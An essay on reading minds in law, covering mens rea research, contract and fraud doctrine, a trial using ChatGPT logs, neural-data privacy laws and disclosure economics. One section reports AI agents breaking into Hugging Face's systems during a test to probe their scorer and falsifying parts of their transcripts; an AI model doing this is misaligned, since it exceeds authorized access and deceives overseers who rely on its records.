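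Other participants rated how much John deserved punishment. Their ratings for knowledge and recklessness differed reliably in only six of the 30 situations, and in one of those they rated recklessness as deserving more punishment. A follow-up, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018), was more encouraging. It found that people eligible for jury service apply the four categories largely as the Code assumes. But these participants also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. More accurate evidence about a defendant's mind would not settle that disagreement.

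### Suitcases in a scanner

The judge Richard Posner once suggested that "maybe there is nothing to read" in the minds of criminals. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, tested part of this doubt by looking for a difference in the brain between knowledge and recklessness. Forty people in an MRI scanner repeatedly decided whether to carry a suitcase through an imaginary checkpoint. They saw between one and five suitcases, one of which held valuable contents, and would get one at random. They knew they would be carrying the contents if there was one suitcase, and that the chance was one in five if there were five. They also saw how likely the guards were to search them.

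Half of the participants saw the risk of a search before the suitcases, and the other half saw it afterwards. For each group, a program predicted from the brain activity whether a person had just seen one suitcase or several.

| Suitcases in the reckless case | Chance of carrying the valuables | Correct when people saw the search risk first | Correct when people saw the suitcases first |
|---|---|---|---|
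| 2 | 50% | 55% | 32% |
| 3 | 33% | 80% | 35% |
| 4 | 25% | 76% | 34% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 32% |

The 55% could be due to chance, and the program never beat chance in the last column. So it failed where recklessness comes closest to knowledge, which is where a jury would most want help. It also failed whenever people had not yet seen the risk of a search, even though the suitcase pictures were the same. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may wait until they have all the information before working out the risks.

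The participants may not have had guilty minds. The instructions mentioned documents and computer chips but left out the word "contraband", to avoid putting off people who dislike breaking the law, and no participant risked prison. The program may therefore have detected certainty, which is only part of what courts mean by knowledge.

Vilares and colleagues say it would be "absurd" to reduce the assessment of a defendant's mental state to classifying brain data. They scanned people at the moment of decision, but real suspects are rarely in a scanner when they commit a crime. For a digital mind, a saved file of its state at that moment could solve this problem. But the researchers' program also learned from labels they had assigned by common sense, assuming that someone who takes the only suitcase knows what is in it, and any inspector would need similar labels.

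*Looking for the right intention* (2015) criticizes laboratory studies of the will for using intentions, such as moving a finger now, that courts seldom have to assess. It contrasts a serial killer with an executioner. Both intend to kill, so detecting that intention in their minds would not show which one committed a crime.

### A farm sold on a restaurant bill

In December 1952, W. O. Lucy offered A. H. Zehmer $50,000 for his farm over drinks in a Virginia restaurant. Zehmer wrote on the back of a bill that he and his wife agreed to sell, and both Zehmers signed it. He later said he had been joking and had only wanted to make Lucy admit that he didn't have the money. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Virginia's highest court made the Zehmers sell. The two men had discussed the deal for at least half an hour, and Zehmer had rewritten the note to cover his wife's share, so Lucy had good reason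 to take it seriously.

In Lucy v. Zehmer, the court applied the objective theory of contract, under which people's words and conduct bind them if a reasonable person would take them as agreement, whatever they privately meant. Zehmer would still lose even if a saved copy of his mind from the evening he signed proved that he was joking. In 1911 the judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who used words in an unusual sense would be held to their usual meaning even if twenty bishops proved what he had intended, so Hand evidently didn't see the rule as a substitute for missing evidence of intent.

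The better reason for the rule is that other people act on what we say. Within two days, Lucy had arranged for his brother to pay half the price and hired a lawyer to check who owned the land. If private meanings counted, Lucy could not safely have done either, and the payroll client could not safely plan her summer around a promised delivery date. Zehmer could have avoided the trouble more easily than Lucy, by not signing.

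But the rule also protects courts from people who regret a bargain and falsely claim to have been joking, and courts would no longer need that protection if judges could check what people had meant. Judges could release someone who proved he was joking if he paid the other side's expenses, which in Lucy's case were mainly a lawyer's fee. Lucy would lose the farm, though, and buyers would have to allow for the chance that a seller was privately joking.

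Inspection before signing could change the result without changing the rule. Zehmer would have won if Lucy had known that he was joking, and a client who reads a contractor's mind as it signs would know. Courts also consider what people had reason to know. If inspection were cheap, a judge might decide that a client who chose not to look had reason to know what she would have found. Clients who respect their contractors' privacy would then bear the loss from any misunderstanding.

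### Promises that nobody meant to keep

Secret intentions already matter in one kind of contract case. If a payroll contractor promises to deliver, means it, and later walks out, it has broken a contract and usually owes the client only what she lost. If it never meant to deliver, it has committed promissory fraud. She can then also ask for punitive damages, and in many places prosecutors can charge the contractor with a crime. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass explain in *Insincere Promises* (2005) that someone who makes a promise usually also represents that they intend to keep it, and that representation can be false on the day they make it.

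Currently, the client has to prove the contractor's intention from circumstances. Courts generally don't accept non-delivery alone as proof, since people who sincerely intend to deliver sometimes fail. She would need further evidence, such as proof that the contractor had already sold all its working hours in June to someone else, or had made the same promise to five other clients and delivered to none.

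Some courts refused to treat a false promise as a crime. In 1946 a federal appeals court in Washington worried that any debtor might face prosecution if a jury believed he had never meant to pay. California's Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in 1954, partly because juries have to infer intent in other crimes too. Reliable inspection of minds would remove most of the worry, because it would clear honest debtors as well as expose dishonest ones.

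Inspecting minds would also raise questions that courts can now mostly avoid. A contractor that intends to deliver unless a rival offers double the fee has only a conditional intention, but so does nearly everyone who makes a promise, since a high enough offer would change their mind. Judges would have to decide how likely the condition must be before the promise counts as insincere. Some contractors would turn out to have had no settled intention when they signed. And if Kavka was right about the toxin puzzle, some contractors that take the whole fee in advance could not promise sincerely, however hard they tried.

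### A suspect's conversations with a chatbot

American courts mostly exclude lie detector results but readily admit what a defendant wrote. In June 2026 Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former Uber driver, stood trial for lighting a fire in Los Angeles on New Year's Day 2025. Prosecutors said it smouldered underground for six days before becoming the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. Investigators read thousands of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he used like a diary, according to América TeVé's *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado*. He had asked it why he was so angry all the time. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reported that, months before the fire, he had also repeatedly asked for pictures of a city in flames and cursed at the chatbot when it objected to the violence.

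Prosecutors used Rinderknecht's ChatGPT logs to argue that he wanted revenge on the rich. The jury split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal, and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said that the logs proved nothing and that she often talked to ChatGPT herself (Thubron, 2026, *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*).

At the retrial, prosecutors said less about his resentment and more about his phone's location data, which put him about nine metres from the flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). They still used one message from that night, which he sent to ChatGPT while calling the emergency services: "Are you at fault if a fire is lit because of your cigarettes?" The jury convicted him on both counts on 20 November 2026. Because prosecutors had changed several things for the retrial, the verdict doesn't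 show how much the message mattered.

On its own, Rinderknecht's question could have come from a smoker who had dropped a cigarette by accident or from an arsonist preparing an excuse. Prosecutors argued that he was building an alibi, and noted that he had recorded his screen while he asked it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire that killed 12* (2026). The recording supports their argument better than the question's wording does, because people seldom record a private worry. His lawyer called his angry texts "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act".

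*Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, argues that what people type to chatbots is close to unguarded thought because they write without an audience in mind. If the prosecutors were right, however, the question about cigarettes was meant for an audience. The article also claims that courts have traditionally treated actions, not thoughts, as evidence, but prosecutors have long used diaries to prove intent.

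The article is right that these records are unusually full and that courts have done little to protect them. It reports that in *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff denied legal privilege to a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude, even though they were meant to inform his discussions with his lawyer. In a copyright case, another court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

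### Why the agents broke in

The written reasoning of AI agents gives investigators a fuller record than a suspect's chats. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade the agents, and not by stealing the answers.

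The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method, so they would have had little use for stolen answers. This also supports the conclusion, much as a jury would consider what a burglar knew when judging intent.

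There are also reasons for caution. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Finally, a motive attributed to the group may not apply to every agent.

Criminal courts distinguish motive from intent. A student who breaks into an office to learn how examiners mark papers has intentionally broken in, even if he leaves the answers alone. His motive may still help the university decide what to lock up. The same distinction applies to the agents that recognized the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

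### Punishing an intention

In 1927 New York's highest court considered the case of four men whom police had arrested as they drove around looking for a man they planned to rob of a payroll. The court accepted that they intended the robbery, but overturned the conviction for attempt because they had not come close enough to carrying it out. The men would probably be guilty under the Model Penal Code, which requires only a "substantial step" towards the crime and lists searching for the victim as an example. Both approaches require an act as well as intent. Even the English statute of 1351 that made it treason to "imagine" the king's death required proof of an open deed.

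One reason for requiring an act is that it shows a person is serious. If a court could verify intentions directly, it would no longer need an act for this purpose, but the other reasons for the requirement are harder to dismiss.

The robbers could have changed their minds and gone home at any point, and the Code excuses someone who voluntarily abandons an attempt. If merely intending the robbery were a crime, they would have had less reason to stop. With a digital suspect, a prosecutor could run 100 copies forward and see how many commit the robbery. If 93 do, convicting the original on this evidence carries about a 7% risk of punishing someone who would have stopped. If all 100 do, the objection that the suspect might have stopped nearly disappears. But the copies would not know that the police had discovered the plan, and telling the original might be enough to make it give up.

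A man who shoots at someone and misses deserves punishment even if he harms nobody, so the harmlessness of an intention isn't a sufficient objection to punishing it. The difference is that the shooter can't call the bullet back, while a person who only intends to shoot still controls whether anything happens.

Punishing intentions would also be less necessary if the police could read them. The police now have to arrest people early because they may not get another chance. If they knew about a planned payroll robbery, they could warn the man carrying the money or have it kept in the bank. If robbers knew that the police would almost always catch them afterwards, the existing punishment for robbery would deter more of them.

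The objection that people can't control their thoughts is weaker for intentions than for passing thoughts. People can't help imagining a robbery, but they can usually decide not to commit one. It would be unfair to punish someone for only imagining it, so an inspector would have to distinguish reliably between imagining a crime and intending to commit it.

The hardest case is someone who intends a mass poisoning, whose copies all go through with it, and who doesn't give up when warned. Few people would want to leave such a person free. The authorities could confine them without calling it punishment, much as they quarantine people with dangerous infections. But the confinement might last as long as a prison sentence and have fewer safeguards. American states, for example, can commit dangerous people with a mental illness to hospital on weaker proof than a criminal conviction requires.

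## Laws that protect mental privacy

Locking up a man because copies of his mind carried out a poisoning would probably conflict with Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976 that most states have accepted. Article 18 gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may sometimes limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but they may not limit thought itself, even in a national emergency.

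### Freedom of thought

*The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) divides the right to freedom of thought into three parts: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may penalize them for their thoughts, and nobody may manipulate their thoughts. The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights wrote in 1993 that no one can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. But no treaty defines "thought", and people rarely invoke the right in court, presumably because governments have had no way to learn thoughts that people kept to themselves.

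The American cases mostly concern sexual thoughts about minors. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette*, a man with convictions for child sex offences watched children in a park, had sexual thoughts about them and left without approaching them. An anonymous caller reported him, and the city banned him from all its parks. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2004, reasoning that the city was responding to his visit to the park as well as to his thoughts. If a mind reader had found the same thoughts in a man who stayed at home, the city would have had no conduct to justify a ban.

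Because the right is absolute, much depends on how courts define thought. A judge who considers some inspection reasonable can allow it only by deciding that what the inspector read was not a thought. McCarthy-Jones wants the definition to include internet searches and diaries, as thinking that people do outside their heads. Under that definition, prosecutors probably could not have used Jonathan Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT, or the diary of a murderer who had written down his plan. Few legislators would accept that, and a right that broad would probably not stay absolute for long.

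### The right to silence

The covenant also protects defendants from having to testify against themselves. The Fifth Amendment gives Americans a similar right, which the Supreme Court limited in *Schmerber v. California* (1966). The police had a doctor take blood from a driver who objected, and the test showed that he was drunk. The Court held that the government may not force a suspect to testify or communicate, but may make him supply physical evidence such as blood or fingerprints.

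A brain scan could count as either physical evidence or testimony under the Fifth Amendment. The scanner measures blood flow, but the examiner wants to know what the suspect remembers. The Supreme Court remarked in *Schmerber v. California* that forcing someone to take a lie detector test would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". That remark did not decide the question, and no American court seems to have ruled on a compelled brain scan.

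In "Incriminating Thoughts" (2012), the law professor Nita Farahany argued that two categories of evidence, physical and testimonial, are too few. She distinguished evidence that identifies a person, evidence that the body produces automatically, evidence already recorded in papers or memories, and answers given aloud or silently. Suppose police want to know where a robber buried a knife. If they ask him and a decoder picks up the words "under the shed" as he thinks them, he has in effect answered, and the privilege against self-incrimination should protect him. If a scanner can find the memory without any question, the memory looks more like an old diary, and American courts give little protection to papers that people wrote voluntarily. A digital suspect would be worse off, because its saved file contains all its memories and investigators could search them without asking it anything.

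India's Supreme Court was more protective, banning compulsory brain tests in *Selvi*. But Moens reports in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens' minds* that Indian police have used one such test in hundreds of cases over two decades. Some of those cases will predate the ruling.

In England, silence can count against a defendant. Under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a jury may draw inferences if he relies at trial on a fact he didn't mention to the police when he could reasonably have been expected to. It may also draw them if he refuses to testify, but it can't convict him on his silence alone. In the United States, a prosecutor may not suggest to the jury that a defendant's refusal to testify is a sign of guilt.

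English juries may also draw inferences when a suspect refuses, without good cause, to give an intimate sample such as blood. If Parliament extended this rule to brain scans, suspects could still refuse a scan, but juries could draw inferences from the refusal. At present, suspects could justify refusing by saying that the scanners are unreliable. If scanners were accurate, suspects would have little reason to give except a wish for privacy, and unravelling would become more likely.

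UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on neurotechnology in criminal justice in October 2026. It recommends that states require explicit consent and, according to allAfrica's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?*, calls for bans on coercive uses. Consent will protect suspects only if they can refuse without being disadvantaged, so the recommendation fits badly with a rule like the English one.

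### Neurorights and the Chilean headset

In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four new human rights, which people now call neurorights. Cognitive liberty is the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it. Mental privacy protects brain data, mental integrity protects against harmful interference, and psychological continuity protects a person's sense of identity from unwanted changes. The same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues argued in *Nature* that companies should keep neural data private unless people explicitly opt in to sharing it, and that governments should strictly regulate its sale.

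Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity. Under the free licence, Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without paying. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it had removed identifying details from the data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device.

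Supporters of neurorights often cite this ruling. But the judges also relied on older guarantees of privacy and psychological integrity, so Girardi might have won without the amendment.

### American states and their definitions

Colorado passed the first American law on neural data in 2024, and California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont followed, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. The table compares the five laws, based on Spivack and Victory's *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (2025) and, for Vermont, Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026).

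| State | In force from | Nervous system covered | When the protection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral | The company needs consent, but only if it uses or means to use the data to identify someone |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral | The consumer can limit the use of data that a company collects to infer characteristics about them |
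| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral | The company needs consent to collect the data, and separate consent to share them |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central only | The company needs consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary for its purpose |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Central only | The company needs consent, and the use must also be reasonably necessary for the original purpose |

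The Connecticut and Vermont laws cover data from the central nervous system, meaning the brain and spinal cord, so they apparently would not cover a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm. A Colorado company that guessed its customers' moods but never used the data to identify anyone could argue that the state's law did not apply to it. Montana's law applies to organizations that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data, which may leave out a firm that only makes headsets. It also excludes information about the physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation, so it would not cover the EyeDetect lie detector, which tracks pupils.

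Vermont's law has the strictest limits on use. A company that collects brain signals to run a meditation app can't use them for advertising just because the customer agreed to the collection. The company might try to get around this limit by listing advertising among its purposes from the start, but Cooley thinks it's unclear whether that would work. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it if a company misuses their data.

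In September 2026, Delaware became the sixth state to protect neural data. Its amendments, which take effect in January 2027, add neural data to the categories that need consent. The National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates* explains that they also cover inferences from other information when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive characteristic. This rule would probably apply if a shop deduced from someone's purchases that she was depressed, even though nobody had measured her brain.

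More laws may follow, since Cooley (2026) counted nine neural data bills in six states in the first six weeks of the year. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but only case by case (Antonopoulos, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*). The MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Commission to study neural data and recommend rules, but the bill would not itself prohibit anything.

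### Emotions at work and school

Consent offers little protection to an employee who fears losing her job, so some legislators have banned certain uses. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

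The ban applies to biometric data, such as a face, a voice or brain signals, so software that infers an employee's mood from the text of her emails seems to be allowed. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban itself mentions only emotions, so it may not cover a scanner that detects whether an employee plans to resign. The Act classes polygraphs and similar AI tools used by police or border officials as high-risk, which allows their use but gives their makers and users extra duties.

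California enacted Assembly Bill 1883 in September 2026. From January 2027, employers there may not use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law covers tools that collect communications, so it may apply to emails, which the European ban does not cover. But the maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and employers may still use the tools to ensure safety.

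The safety exception will probably allow the most common use of brain sensors at work, detecting tiredness. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners. A researcher in the article expects employers to begin by monitoring fatigue and then use the data for other management decisions. Farahany fears workers may avoid even thinking about organizing a union.

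UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers neural data and other data from which someone could infer a mental state. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) points out that India's data protection law still has no special category for either kind of data.

### Whether brain data need their own rules

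The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argued in 2022 that states should not adopt the proposed neurorights and that lobbying for them should stop. He thought adding rights too freely weakens those people already have, and that the proposals treat the brain as more special than it is. He wanted courts and legislators to develop existing rights, such as freedom of thought, instead. Ienca and others reply that those rights date from a time when nobody could read a brain and therefore lack protections people now need.

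Kellmeyer, in *'Neurorights'*, takes a position between the two. He thinks the main problem is a lack of ways to apply fundamental rights, however well philosophers define them. Vermont's experience in 2026 supports his view. Its legislature passed a separate act on neurological rights that recognizes mental privacy and freedom of thought, but lawmakers had removed every enforceable provision, leaving only an instruction to study the subject. The state's ordinary privacy law, not the new act, will require companies to change their practices.

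A different objection is that brain data deserve no special treatment, because companies can learn what people think in other ways. McCarthy-Jones describes how researchers have predicted personal details from the pages people liked on Facebook. If an employer finds out that an employee is depressed, it makes little difference to her whether he learned it from a brain-sensing headband or from her shopping. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours rules about how data are used, partly because they would interfere less with basic research.

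I think rules about how data is used are right in principle, since the harm usually comes from what the reader does with the data. But they are harder to enforce than rules about collection, because an employee can rarely prove what influenced her manager, while an inspector can easily check whether a company sells headbands that record brain signals. People also have much less control over their brain signals than over what they post on Facebook. A ban on collecting brain data at work, combined with rules on what employers may infer from other data, would address both problems, and the California law partly does this.

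There is little good evidence about what the public wants. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* describes a citizens' jury of 20 people that the UK's data protection regulator convened in 2026 to discuss neurotechnology. Jurors were surprised that British law does not automatically give brain data the extra protection it gives health data. They wanted a new legal category for brain data and a rule that companies must ask people to opt in. Unlike most survey respondents, they had time to learn about the subject, but 20 people can't represent a country. They also believed that brain data inherently capture subconscious thoughts and intentions, which is more than current decoders can do.

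In 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 10,000 American adults about brain chips that would improve people's thinking. It found that 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. These results show unease about implants, but not how much privacy people would give up for a useful device.

### Whether these laws could protect a digital mind

These laws would give almost no protection to an emulated contractor that wanted to keep its thoughts from its client. Montana defines neural activity as the activity of neurons or glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, and an emulation has neither. The other state laws refer to the nervous system of an individual or a consumer, and the European ban protects only natural persons. Article 18 has the most promising wording because it gives its right to "everyone", but the covenant bases its rights on the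 dignity of "the human person".

The laws might apply to the brain scan used to make the emulation. The state definitions cover measurements of brain activity, so a scan of the wiring in a preserved brain could fall outside them. The UN report's definition is broader and includes data about the structure of the nervous system.

However, any rights over the scan would belong to the human original. Montana lets people withdraw their consent and request the destruction of their data. If a court treated an emulation's file as data about its original, the original could use a privacy law to have the emulation deleted, as Girardi had his recordings deleted, and so end another person's life. Legislators could avoid this by giving the emulation its own rights, or by ending the original's rights over the file once the emulation starts to run.

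Making digital minds legal persons would not be enough either. American corporations are legal persons that can sign contracts and sue, but they can't claim the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. A contractor with the same status could sign the payroll contract and still have no right to silence. Some states have moved in the opposite direction, including Utah, which passed a law in 2024 barring its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. A court would have to decide whether an emulation counts as AI.

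Even if legislators replaced "nervous system" with a term that included software, the consent rules would also have to change. They assume that a person can refuse, take off the headset and leave. Whoever holds a digital mind's file could ask it for consent, restore it to its earlier state after a refusal, and ask again in different words until it agreed. A law that relied on consent would have to count refusals too, so someone other than the holder would have to record them.

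## Unequal inspection by owners and states

An inspector can get around a consent rule by restoring a mind and asking again until it agrees. Getting consent is easier when refusing an inspection looks like an admission, because most people will then agree the first time without being forced.

### When silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may all end up doing so, even if the law doesn't require it. Suppose ten payroll contractors differ in skill. The worst would build a system worth $10,000 to a client, the next worst one worth $20,000, and so on up to $100,000. Each can prove its skill through a free inspection of its mind or stay silent, but it can't fake a proof. Clients compete for contractors, so each contractor earns what clients expect its work to be worth.

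If no contractor proves their skill, clients expect $55,000 from each, so the five best would earn more by proving theirs. Once they do, clients know that the other five are the worst and pay them less. The better contractors among those five then have a reason to prove their skill too.

| Value of the silent contractors' work | What clients pay a silent contractor | Who would earn more by proving it |
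|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $100,000 | $55,000 | Those worth $60,000 or more |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | $30,000 | Those worth $40,000 and $50,000 |
| $10,000 to $30,000 | $20,000 | The one worth $30,000 |
| $10,000 and $20,000 | $15,000 | The one worth $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst contractor stays silent, so everyone knows what its work is worth. The ten contractors still earn $550,000 in total, but $125,000 of it has moved from the five worst to the five best.

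A bookkeeper looking for a job would face pressure to let employers read her mind if her rivals did. In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) argues that giving people control over their information won't protect them, because others can press them to share that information. He describes a company that was installing iris scanners across León, Mexico. One of its executives expected everyone to join eventually, because opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

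### Declining one narrow proof

The bookkeeper could use a zero-knowledge proof to show an employer one fact and hide everything else. But once such a proof is available, the employer can draw conclusions from a refusal to provide it. One of Peppet's students complained that another woman was telling every employer she didn't want children in the next five years. This put pressure on the other women to say something similar, whether or not it was true. If employers could verify the claim, women who did want children could no longer protect themselves by lying.

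Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, and 20 of them secretly plan to leave within a year. The employer accepts a proof that an applicant has no such plan. Of the 80 who could give it, 70 do and 10 refuse on principle. That leaves 30 silent applicants, 20 of whom plan to leave, so the employer will think a silent applicant is 67% likely to leave, up from 20% before anyone offered proof. If only two people refused on principle, the figure would be 91%, so people who refuse to protect their privacy face more suspicion when fewer others do the same.

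Peppet thinks privacy advocates will struggle to explain what is wrong with any one small disclosure, although many such disclosures together could leave very little private.

### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If it cost each contractor $12,000 to prove its skill, the three worst would stay silent and earn $20,000 each, because even the best of them, worth $30,000, would have only $18,000 left after paying for the proof. Disliking inspection has the same effect as a fee, so a contractor that would give up $12,000 to keep its mind closed would behave the same way.

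People also misread silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could choose whether to disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receiving players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. If the payroll clients always valued a silent contractor at $45,000, the four worst contractors would stay silent and clients would overpay them by $20,000 on average.

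Unravelling is unequal because it depends on learning from feedback what silence means. An employer who hires thousands of people will learn what an applicant's silence usually means, but someone who changes jobs every few years won't learn the same about employers. Peppet similarly expects that firms may be able to unravel consumers' privacy without consumers being able to make firms disclose much in return.

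Peppet also describes limits observed outside the laboratory. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressings consistently used them and makers of fattier ones did not. A dressing's fat content has no obvious upper limit, so shoppers couldn't easily tell a fairly fatty one from a very fatty one. In a study of about 3,000 college applicants who could choose whether to send their SAT scores, women and African Americans were more likely to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that these groups may have shared a view that the test was unfair. People who think mind inspection is biased might refuse it for the same reason. But Peppet doubts that such norms usually survive when the information is worth a lot of money.

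Disclosure also depends on what the reader can do with the information. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that full disclosure need not follow when the reader only chooses between yes and no. Suppose the client pays a fixed fee and hires any contractor whose work she expects to be worth at least $60,000. Every contractor except the worst could prove that its work is worth at least $20,000 and reveal nothing more. The average for those nine is $60,000, so she is willing to hire any of them. The best contractor gains nothing by proving more, since it already has the job. She would have rejected four of the nine if she had known what their work was worth. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here if the client assumes the worst about any contractor that doesn't prove its work is worth at least $60,000.

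*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with three choices. A product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer buys nothing if she expects it to be below 0.5, the product alone if she expects it to be between 0.5 and 0.75, and the product with an add-on above that. If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the bundle, the seller does best in an equilibrium where products with quality between about 0.25 and 0.31 get the same message as those above about 0.69. The buyer buys the bundle in both cases. She buys something three quarters of the time, compared with half the time under full information.

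Unravelling should therefore be strongest where the inspecting party can adjust a price in small steps, as employers do with pay and insurers with premiums.

### Drivers who let insurers watch

Car insurance is a good place to look for unravelling because safe drivers can now prove they are safe. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. New customers could plug in a device that recorded their driving, including speed, harsh braking and driving at night, for up to six months. They got a discount for agreeing and might get another when they renewed.

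Drivers became 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them, which accounted for 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest came from safer drivers being more likely to sign up, as the theory predicts. But most drivers didn't sign up. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would pay $93 to avoid being monitored. This reluctance kept the unmonitored group from unravelling. Competition also stopped the insurer from charging that group more, since drivers could have moved to a rival.

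An auto insurer that collected driving data kept it to itself. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), this let it undercut rivals for safe drivers while still charging a higher markup over its costs. Customers and insurers together gained about $13 per driver a year. Forcing the insurer to share the data would have lowered premiums for monitored drivers, but the paper reports that this gain would have been smaller than the loss from insurers investing less in monitoring. These estimates depend on a market model's assumptions about how drivers and insurers would respond.

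Unravelling may also be slow. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that many insurers now push customers to accept monitoring by offering discounts of up to 30% or 40% to drivers they consider safe.

People would presumably dislike having their minds read more than having an insurer record their braking, but a salary is also worth far more than an insurance discount. With digital workers, that dislike might disappear from the labor market. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such mind could copy itself to form a huge exploited underclass. If one emulated bookkeeper in a thousand didn't mind being read, employers could hire copies of that one, and the other 999 would have to accept inspection or find other work.

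### Rules against asking, telling and using

Peppet compares three kinds of law that might stop unravelling. "Don't ask" rules forbid employers to ask about matters such as disabilities. They do little on their own, because applicants with good news will volunteer it, and the employer will draw conclusions about the rest. "Don't tell" rules forbid disclosure. American banks, for instance, may not publicize the results of their official examinations, since customers would otherwise abandon any bank that kept quiet. But a law that stopped people from describing themselves to employers would conflict with freedom of speech.

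"Don't use" rules forbid people to act on certain information even if they have it. For example, in 2008 the US Congress barred insurers from acting on genetic information. Peppet thinks such rules are the best option, though they are hard to pass because people with favorable information to share will oppose them. They are also hard to enforce.

A fourth possibility is to make disclosure impossible. Peppet describes a proposal for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they can't open while they are alive. Nobody could treat a refusal to publish the diary as a sign of guilt. A law could similarly require every digital worker's file to have a lock that neither the worker nor the employer can open. The lock would have to be compulsory, because choosing it would look like refusing to disclose. The lock would also stop an honest worker from clearing herself of a false accusation.

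### What the owner of the hardware can read

The bookkeeper can at least refuse to be read and accept the consequences, but an AI system running on its developer's computers can't refuse. Its developer can read and change its activations, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude, without needing its permission.

Outside researchers can inspect the internals only of models that anyone can download. For other models, they depend on what the developer shares. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for example, it worked from what the agents had written. An investigator who could also read activations might notice more, but she would still need a way to check that the developer had given her the right model and hadn't changed it first.

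### Minds inside private computers

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to monitor private computers mainly because someone could abuse a mind inside one without the neighbours hearing anything. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services.

They also give economic reasons. A group of copies may earn its living from what it knows, so a thief who steals one copy steals the whole group's livelihood. If the thief can run the stolen copy, the theft also amounts to kidnapping. And if most people live and work inside computers, most of what the law regulates, from minimum wages to gambling, will happen there too. A government that couldn't look inside those computers couldn't enforce much of its law.

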